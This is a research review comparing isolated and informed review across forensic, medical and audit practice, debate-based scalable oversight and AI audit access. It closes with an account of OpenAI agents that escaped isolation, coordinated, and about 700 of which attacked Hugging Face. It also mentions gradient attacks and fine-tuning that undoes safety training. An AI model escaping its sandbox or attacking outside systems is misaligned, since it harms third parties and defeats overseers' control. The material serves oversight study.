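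*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, found that one cause of the error was the unusual similarity of the two men's prints. But the examiners also reasoned backwards. After finding several points of agreement, they began to see features in the blurred crime-scene print that they had first noticed in Mayfield's. The second examiner also knew that a colleague had declared a match. The examiners didn't know at first that Mayfield was a Muslim, but the inspector general thought his religion later contributed to the FBI's reluctance to reconsider.

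Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) based an experiment on the case in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*. Five experienced examiners each received a pair of prints that they had judged to be a match about five years earlier. They didn't recognise the pair, and a colleague told them it was the one wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

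Five examiners is a small sample, and the false story practically told them the answer. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton used weaker, more ordinary context, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Six examiners each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, half of them with such a claim. They reversed 4 of 24 decisions with the added context and 2 of 24 without it. The difference could easily be chance, and the two reversals without added context show that examiners are sometimes inconsistent anyway. In a larger experiment by Hall and Player (2008), *Will the Introduction of an Emotional Context Affect Fingerprint Analysis and Decision-Making?*, some of the 70 examiners were told that a print came from a murder and the others that it came from a forgery. The type of crime had no measurable effect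 on their conclusions. Context can reverse an expert's judgment, but these experiments don't establish how often it does so in ordinary work.

There is better evidence that independent second opinions catch mistakes. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the pairs from different people, and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. Several examiners judged each pair separately, and the researchers found that a blind second opinion would have caught all the false matches and most of the false exclusions.

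### Breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to call her back for further tests. The second reader may or may not know what the first one decided.

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer et al., 2015) compared blinded and non-blinded second readings on 87,487 mammograms in the southern Netherlands. The screening programme switched between the two every month, so the same clinics used both. It found 83% of cancers with blinded second readers and 76% with non-blinded ones. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to 0.9 more cancers found at screening, 0.6 fewer cancers appearing between screenings, and 4.4 more women called back.

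About one in five of the additional women called back therefore had cancer (0.9 out of 4.4), close to the usual rate in the programme. The other 3.5 were false alarms. Blinding also increased the number of biopsies that found no cancer, from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 women for one kind of needle biopsy and from 4.7 to 5.9 for another.

Results from England look quite different. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict on the screening system. The table gives rates per 1,000 women, except in the last row. A false alarm is a woman who was called back and turned out not to have cancer.

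| | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Cancers found only because of the second reader | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Second reader agrees when the first wants to call a woman back | 61% | 67% |

In England, blinding was associated with fewer women being called back and roughly the same number of cancers found. The difference in cancers is small enough to be due to chance. The English and Dutch results probably differ because the programmes handle disagreements differently. The Dutch programme called back every woman about whom the readers disagreed, so anything that made readers disagree more often also led to more tests. English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group. When an English second reader went along with the first reader's mistaken verdict, the case usually didn't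 get that extra check.

Blinding changed English second readers' decisions only when the first reader wanted to call the woman back. When the first reader had cleared her, the second reader's chance of calling her back was almost the same with or without blinding, about 2.3% for a woman at her first screening. The cancers that the first reader missed were among these cleared women, and seeing the clearance didn't seem to make the second reader less careful. This explains why the second reader found about as many additional cancers in both conditions.

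The English comparison has a weakness, because the centres mostly chose one arrangement or the other. First readers give their verdict before the second reader does, yet they also called back slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% instead of 5.35%), so some of the difference must come from the centres themselves. Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in call-backs at six centres that used both arrangements, which makes it less likely that differences between centres explain the whole difference.

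For AI review, the rule for handling disagreements deserves as much attention as the blinding. A team that acts on every isolated reviewer's objection resembles the Dutch programme and should expect more false alarms than a team that, more like the English programme, sends disputed findings to another reviewer.

### Changing the auditor

An auditor who has worked with the same company for years may no longer question judgments he accepted long ago. A new auditor has no earlier opinion to defend, but also knows less about the business. Governments have argued about this for decades, and some require companies to change their audit firm after a fixed period.

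In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraud was more common in the first three years of an audit relationship, and found no evidence that it was more common in long ones. This suggests that the knowledge lost when a company changes auditors matters. But most of these companies had changed by choice, and troubled companies may change more often, so the result doesn't show what a compulsory change would do.

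Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years since 1975. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New firms charged less in their first year, but their later fees more than made up for the discount. In the United States, most of the largest audit firms told the General Accounting Office for its 2003 study, *Public Accounting Firms*, that mandatory rotation would raise first-year audit costs by more than 20%, but this was an estimate from firms with an interest in keeping their clients.

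Changing the partner in charge while keeping the firm seems to work better. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied this in China, where they could see how often auditors made companies correct their accounts before publication. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look, but also in the departing partner's last year, before anyone had taken a fresh look. The departing partner presumably worked more carefully because a successor was about to examine the accounts.

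The new partner could use the firm's files and ask colleagues who knew the client, whereas a new firm has to learn much more from scratch. This comparison is only suggestive because the studies come from different countries and measure quality differently. Changing firms also ends a financial relationship, so it affects organisational independence as well as what the auditor knows.

### Linear sequential unmasking

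The Mayfield examiners couldn't have done their job without ever looking at Mayfield's print. They could, however, have finished describing the crime-scene print first. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) proposed a procedure based on this idea, *linear sequential unmasking*, in *Context Management Toolbox*. It is a form of staged disclosure, and in a fingerprint case it works as follows:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and marks the features she can see.
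2. She records what she has concluded about it, and how confident she is, before she sees any suspect's print.
3. She receives the suspect's print and compares the two. If she needs further information, she gets it in stages. She doesn't get information that has no bearing on the comparison, such as a confession.
4. She may change her earlier conclusions, but she logs each change and the reason for it. The original record stays in the file.

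A reviewer of the business-day function could follow the same steps. She first reads only the code and records a probable Saturday bug with 80% confidence. She then reads the client's messages, finds the rule that Saturdays are working days, and withdraws the finding, citing that message. If she instead withdraws it after reading only the generator's assurance that the condition "covers the weekend", a reader of the log can see that she changed her mind without new evidence.

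Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded*, extended the procedure to other kinds of expert work. They recommend ordering the information by how relevant, objective and potentially biasing each piece is. A code reviewer might see the test results first, then the client's messages, and the generator's own account last or not at all.

The log can't prevent later information from swaying the reviewer, but it lets someone else see where that might have happened. In *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2015) had 170 examiners mark the features of a print before and after seeing the one to compare it with. After seeing the second print, examiners added or removed features in 90.3% of the cases where they declared a match. Most of those matches were correct, so a change doesn't by itself indicate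 an error. But in the one false match, the examiner had added nearly all of the supporting features during the comparison. A supervisor with time to recheck only a few cases would do well to start with those where the changes were that large.

### Staged disclosure for AI reviewers

Chen and colleagues use staged disclosure to grade answers to the finance tasks built by their system, *VADE*. The judge, a language model, first reads the answer and checks the record of how the solver found its sources. It writes a preliminary audit before it sees the reference answer or the scoring rules. It then rules on every scored item and must settle each concern from the preliminary audit before giving a verdict.

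A judge that started with the reference answer might confirm that a response reached the expected conclusion and overlook a false claim in the same response. In one task, a bank's reserve for bad loans had risen by 33%, but its loans had grown by 39%, so the larger reserve didn't show that the loans had become worse. All six models tested reached this conclusion, but none passed because three also attributed the increase to the bank's acquisitions without support from the sources, and the other three made different mistakes.

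Human reviewers who didn't know the judge's rulings agreed with 96.7% of those on individual items and 81.7% of those on whole answers. This is good evidence that the grading is reliable, but not that the preliminary audit makes it reliable, because the figures combine 30 finance answers with 30 law answers, and the law judge scores items without a preliminary audit.

*VADE* also checks its tasks in stages, but gives each stage to a different reviewer. The first sees only what a solver would see, and sent back 22% of the finance tasks and 7% of the law tasks. Another reviewer then sees the reference answer and reviews the task for consistency. The first reviewer has not seen that answer, so never has to disregard it. Sion and April's verifier, by contrast, did both stages, writing tests from the specification and then continuing with the code in view.

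In Liu and Gao's experiment with tool reports, which tested staging more directly, staging gave little protection against false assurances. Recording a first judgment may help little if the model abandons that judgment as soon as it reads something reassuring.

### Separate sessions to find and confirm errors

Staged disclosure gives one reviewer more information over time. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, instead divide the search for errors and the decision about them between separate model calls. Their system, OSVerify, filters mathematical proofs before a human expert spends time on them:

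1. A *proposer* looks for errors in the whole proof, then in smaller parts of it. It always has the complete proof in view, because a step judged out of context can look wrong when it isn't.
2. A *validator* receives the problem, the proof and one suspected error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system repeats this 16 times for each suspected error.
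3. The system rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one suspected error reaches a set threshold.

The threshold depends on how many valid proofs the user is willing to reject. The table shows the share of invalid proofs the system rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. In "voting", the same model judges the whole proof 16 times. The researchers used fairly weak models to simulate a situation where the problems are too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably.

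| Model and method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof (research problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The gain matters most when valid proofs are rare. If p is the share of proofs that are valid, the number an expert has to read for each valid one that survives the filter is:

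```
1 + (1 − p) · (1 − invalid proofs rejected)
    / [p · (1 − valid proofs rejected)]
```

Suppose one proof in ten is valid and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. With the Putnam figures for gpt-oss-120b, the expert would read about 6.8 proofs for each valid one after voting, and about 3.8 after OSVerify.

The main results are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. The sets are also small. A 5% limit allows only two wrong rejections among the 50 valid Putnam proofs and one among the 35 valid First Proof solutions. When the limit was zero, the untrained gpt-oss-120b version rejected no invalid Putnam proofs.

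In a more convincing separate check, the researchers set the threshold on 100 other valid proofs, aiming to reject no more than 10% of valid proofs. OSVerify then rejected 47 of the 58 invalid Putnam proofs and 3 of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected 17 invalid proofs and 1 valid one. Extra computing doesn't explain the advantage. When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per proof, with the 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 86.2% of the invalid Putnam proofs and voting rejected 41.4%.

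These results support asking a second session about a specific suspected error, but they aren't evidence for hiding information, because the validator reads the whole proof and the proposer's argument against it. The comparison also doesn't test a single session that both proposes and confirms errors, so it can't show how much separating the two steps contributes. The validator's success fits Liu and Gao's finding that models are good at checking a specific alarm against the code, since OSVerify passes only alarms between sessions, not assurances.

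OSVerify also reported mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results survived after corrections. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OSVerify running on GPT-5.6 Sol found an error in a number theory paper after 12 rounds of review with other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had found none. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and co-wrote the number theory paper, so this isn't an independent test. One success is also weak evidence of how often the system would beat a stronger model, or how many false alarms an author would have to check.

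### From people to models

A fingerprint examiner can't forget a confession once she has heard about it, so her laboratory has to keep it from her in advance or find another examiner. A developer can give the same model the same artifact in two fresh sessions, one with the context and one without, and see whether the verdict changes. To make this comparison with people, Dror and his colleagues had to wait years and disguise the cases. The developer can also repeat both versions many times, which would help separate the effect of context from the inconsistency that Dror and Charlton found even when context wasn't a factor.

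Because a model can be reset, staged disclosure can also use either one session or two. If the model records its judgment and then receives the new information in the same session, its first verdict is in its own earlier turn, where Tsui found that models often fail to correct errors. A developer could instead start a fresh session and give the model both the verdict and the new information in a user message. The model might still defer to the earlier verdict, so developers should test both arrangements.

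A model reviewer can also make up for missing context faster than a human can. New audit firms in Italy seem to have needed years to learn about their clients, whereas a model can read the client's messages as soon as it has recorded its first judgment. Staged disclosure is therefore more attractive for models than for people, provided that the records are complete and short enough to use.

The benefit of a blind second opinion carries over less well to AI review. Fingerprint examiners rarely made the same false match, so a second examiner could catch the first one's error. Two sessions of one model have far more in common than two colleagues do, and the small models in Jin et al. often repeated their mistakes on a fresh attempt.

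A first reviewer's verdict may also influence human and model reviewers differently. The English screening readers followed a colleague who flagged a problem but were no less careful after a colleague found none, while the model in Liu and Gao's experiment challenged reports of problems and tended to accept assurances that there were none. If that pattern is common among models, hiding a first reviewer's "no problems found" could matter more than hiding its list of suspected errors.

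## Debate before a judge who lacks the debaters' information

In OSVerify, the session that rules on a suspected error reads only the case against the proof. Debate adds a second model that argues the other side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the best-known experiments, the judge knows much less than the debaters. The results suggest that this ignorance makes judges worse, and the researchers didn't impose it to help judges find more errors.

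### How a debate is supposed to work

In the simplest version, two models receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training would reward the models for winning, and only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about counting prime numbers, and a smaller version of their example also works. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25.

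1. Alice has to split her count into two halves. She says that there are 16 primes up to 50 and 10 above it. The other debater, Bob, knows that there are only 15 up to 50, so he disputes that half.
2. Alice splits the disputed half again, and Bob again picks the part that is wrong.
3. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number. If Alice has to claim that 49 is prime, the judge can check that it is 7 × 7.

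The judge never has to count the primes herself, and doubling the range adds only one more split. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Debate could also help when there is too much material for the judge to read, because the debaters can point out the parts that matter. Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits and an image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. They point out that this works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal.

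### Debates about a story the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used written stories instead of pictures. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, both answers and three rounds of debate, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

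The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, a method from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. With only two answers, a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time.

| What the judge had | Language model judges | Human judges |
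|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story, without a debate | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Debate did better than consultancy because there was an opponent. In 74% of the consultancies where human judges reached the wrong verdict, the reason was that they couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can quote the evidence that the other side left out. Having an opponent also affected how persuasiveness changed accuracy, with judges growing more accurate as debaters became more persuasive but less accurate as consultants did.

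Language model judges were most accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations, less accurate when they saw arguments as well, and least accurate with arguments alone. So the judges gained from having two opponents choose the evidence, but they would have done better without the arguments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. On the three tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and unaided answering for all but the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it could read the article, and the researchers conclude that "information is best used directly". When nothing was hidden, on tasks such as mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro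 did worse as a judge after a debate than when it answered alone.

Critics have objected that consultancy is too easy to beat, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is much less useful than most real advisers. Kenton and colleagues therefore also studied cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text-only tasks, that answer was right 84% to 88% of the time. Judges tended to follow a lone adviser whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected right answers somewhat more often.

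### Why the experiments hide the text

These experiments are meant to test whether a person could supervise a system more capable than herself. The researchers needed a judge at a disadvantage, so they hid the text from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) says explicitly that it creates the capability gap this way.

Khan and colleagues had first tried debate without hiding anything from the judge. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it did worse than a model answering alone on nine of ten benchmarks. The weaker Claude 2 didn't improve either when it judged debates between GPT-4 models. A judge that already knows enough to answer can ignore the debate, so hiding the story forces it to rely on what the debaters say.

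The judge's lack of access to the story is therefore a handicap that debate is meant to overcome. An isolated reviewer of the business-day function doesn't see the conversation but still has the code under review. Withholding the story from a judge is more like asking someone to review the function from a few quoted lines.

Language model judges were wrong 7.5% of the time when they could read the story, and about 24% of the time when they saw a debate instead. Debate recovered only about 60% of the accuracy they lost by not seeing the story. The loss of accuracy for human judges is less certain. They scored 88% with a debate, close to the 89% for people who read the story, but the 89% came from different people and a broader set of questions. Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expected informed judges to score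 at least 89%.

### Newer experiments with nothing hidden

By 2026, models differed enough in ability that researchers no longer had to hide information from the judge to create a gap between debater and judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, showed judges the whole problem and the proposed answer. On one set of visual logic puzzles, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% by itself, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

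One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In debates, a second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The researchers measured the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. Each gain is relative to a judge that heard only the proposer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
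| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, could be chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, could be chance |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at recognising wrong answers than the judge was on its own, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Because the two differences occurred together, five pairings can't show which matters more.

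Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Further rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Rebuttals may matter more in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, letting the first debater reply helped more when the judge was weaker. Training with a weakened judge and a reply produced nearly the same accuracy as training with a standard judge and no reply.

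*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. Participants chose between two statements about a technology such as supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but stayed at about 50% after a consultancy.

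The size of this benefit is uncertain, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If some people were unsure and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen anyway. Two other groups, which read debates before discussing them with others, started at about 50% and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate improved human judgments and consultancy didn't, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

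The results for model judges are less clear than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the larger models already knew over 84% of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people did. When Carro and colleagues instructed these models to hold true or false beliefs, so that they started at about 50%, as people had, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10. It's hard to know whether the debate persuaded them or they stopped following the instruction.

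Debate can therefore help even when nothing is hidden from the judge, which the 2024 experiments had left in doubt. This benefit depends on the critic knowing something the judge doesn't and on the judge being willing to check it.

### Hearing both sides or neither

A debate judge hears arguments from both sides that an isolated reviewer doesn't, which affects the errors each can find. Suppose both debaters have read the conversation about the business-day function. One says that counting Saturdays is a mistake, and the other quotes the client's remark that Saturdays are working days. The judge learns about the rule without reading a long transcript, while a reviewer with only the code would raise a false alarm. If the client later withdrew the remark, the first debater can quote the withdrawal. As in the story experiments, someone has to check the quotations, or the defender could invent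 a client remark.

An isolated reviewer is better placed than a debate judge to find errors that nobody has mentioned. If the debate is about Saturdays and the function also mishandles public holidays, the judge has little reason to look at holidays. Debaters may also draw the judge's attention away from a problem. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions. In two of them, the dishonest debater had got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

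Pointing out an error also isn't enough if the judge doesn't understand it. Of 12 wrong verdicts on a logic task, 11 resulted from the judge's own faulty reasoning, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw. One-sided explanations can make a judge too lenient. An opponent helps counter this, but the judge still has to work out who is right.

Elasky and colleagues come closest to comparing the two methods. In one condition the judge saw only the problem and the answer, as an isolated reviewer would. The critic took its position before either side had made a speech, so it was also a kind of isolated reviewer, though more capable than the judge. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's statement scored within three points of the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict instead. The results therefore support using a stronger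 reviewer more than they support having two sides argue. They can't show whether the critic benefited from isolation, because no critic read the proposer's defence before taking a position.

### When both debaters are wrong

In the example with primes, the judge depends on Bob to dispute the right half. If Bob also believes 49 is prime, he too counts 26 primes and has nothing to dispute. Two copies of one model may well share such a belief. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers rather than by inventing objections to right ones. An isolated reviewer that shares the generator's belief will miss the same error, but the judge in a debate may be more confident because two debaters agreed.

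Requiring one debater to object would ensure that someone argues against the shared belief. However, an objection that a debater has to make is no evidence of a fault. Suppose that 20% of functions are faulty, and that a critic who is free to agree objects to 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. An objection then raises the chance of a fault from 20% to 60%:

```
(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.60
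```

If the critic must always object, the chance stays at 20% until the judge has examined the objection. Compulsory objections could still uncover shared errors, but the judge would also have to check an objection to every sound function.

A model may also argue badly for something it doesn't believe. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. If both models share a false belief, the one assigned the true answer would presumably concede. The story experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because the researchers always included the correct answer as one of the two options, which nobody can do when a model reviews new work.

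### Recording a view before the debate

Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's opinion before the debate and again afterwards, much as in staged disclosure. But the first opinion was about a topic, not a review of finished work. Every judge gave one, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer first makes judges more careful or more stubborn.

It does offer some evidence for keeping judges apart after the debate. In one group, people who discussed what they had read stayed at about 62% to 63% accuracy. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, but combining separate votes didn't lower it.

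None of these experiments held a debate about the findings of an isolated review. A reviewer could read only the business-day function and list suspected errors, and two debaters who had the client's messages could then argue about each one. The debate might remove false alarms caused by missing context, but it couldn't recover errors the reviewer had missed unless the debaters could also raise new ones. Researchers could test whether the debate is worth the extra computing by comparing it with a single model that checks the reviewer's findings against the same messages.

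## How much auditors and red teams should see

An auditor of an AI developer has a bigger job than a reviewer of one file. She may have to determine whether a model is safe to release, whether the developer followed its own rules while training it, or why the model misbehaved. The evidence is spread across the model, the training data, the logs and staff members' memories, and the developer holds nearly all of it.

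Organisational independence, which people often say such an auditor should have, doesn't require isolation. A university researcher who can only type questions into the public chat window is both independent and isolated. But an auditor could in principle see everything and still be free of the developer's interests and conclusions, though the company that supplies the information often attaches conditions to it.

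### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- Black-box: the auditor writes inputs and reads the outputs.
- Grey-box: the auditor also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- White-box: the auditor has the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further.
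- De facto white-box: the auditor can run the same procedures through an interface but can't copy the weights.
- Outside-the-box: the auditor gets source code, training data, documentation, deployment details or the results of the developer's own tests.

The last kind is the closest to what a generator's production context is for a single artifact. It can accompany any of the others.

They argue against relying on outputs alone, first because there are far too many possible inputs to test. A black-box test can show that a fault exists, but without further assumptions it can't show that there is none. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks of, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. If the product filters out harmful answers, the auditor can't study the model separately from the filter. Asking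 the model to explain an answer helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

White-box access also lets an auditor use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, to search for inputs that make the model fail. Such searches on open models produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. This sometimes undoes nearly all of its safety training and reveals abilities that the training had suppressed but not removed.

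Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's internal activations, she can test whether a classifier can use them to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If every classifier she tries fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to users' politics, although a better classifier might succeed.

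Outside-the-box information helps auditors decide where to look. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can choose different ones.

The paper draws on studies of separate techniques, not on an experiment comparing what several teams find when given different access to the same model. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, a company that audits AI models and would benefit from more access. Still, its conclusion fits Luo and colleagues' experiment, in which an AI auditor found many more faulty papers when it had the logs and code.

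*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access. It works for any kind of model, an auditor can easily repeat the queries, and it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper goes too far when it also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings of the test. The two papers disagree less than their difference in emphasis suggests, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

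Developers usually refuse stronger access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest restricted interfaces, secure rooms at the developer's offices and confidentiality agreements, and point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. This kind of secrecy protects the developer's property, whereas isolated review is meant to protect the reviewer's judgment.

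### Red teams with and without directions

A red team attacks a system to find its failures before anyone else does. An inside team knows how the developer trained the model and what went wrong in earlier tests. Outsiders know less, but NPR reports that they bring specialised knowledge and a different perspective, so they can think of new ways to probe a system. For example, engineers who trained a model in English to refuse requests for phishing emails might assume that it also refuses them in Korean. An outsider who hasn't heard this assumption might test the same requests in Korean.

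Ignorance is expensive when failures are rare, however. Suppose that a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, and that all the failures concern one topic, which accounts for 1% of prompts. Within that topic, one prompt in 1,000 fails. A team that can afford 10,000 random prompts has these chances of finding a failure:

```
prompts on any topic:        1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000  ≈  10%
prompts on the right topic:  1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^10,000    >  99.9%
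```

Now suppose the developer suggests a topic and is right 70% of the time. A team that follows the suggestion finds a failure in about 70% of cases, seven times as often as a team that knows nothing. Withholding the suggestion from every team would do more harm than good, even though it's sometimes wrong.

A second team could help with that remaining 30%. Suppose it picks its own topic and is right in a third of the cases where the developer is wrong. If each team gets half of the prompts, at least one of them finds a failure about 79% of the time. This gain disappears if the second team hears the developer's suggestion first and adopts it. The second team is useful here because it has a different idea of where to look, and not hearing the suggestion only helps it keep that idea.

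Staged disclosure would therefore suit a red team. The team could write down what it considers most dangerous and test that first, then read the developer's results and test again. Casper and colleagues say that knowing the results of internal tests is especially useful for choosing complementary ones, and the second stage would preserve that benefit. However, outsiders would spend some of the first stage rediscovering known problems.

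Both outsiders and insiders would probably miss some failures if they could only type prompts. Automated searches with white-box access can produce attacks that look like gibberish to people. According to Casper and colleagues, human testers would be very unlikely to find these by intuition.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

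METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour, which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI defined the period under investigation. The scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies and a later break-in to its infrastructure. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

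The original plan was two days of work with a small set of records. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and they saw more as the work went on.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Entries from the agents' message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 150,000, later 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

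OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check what this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

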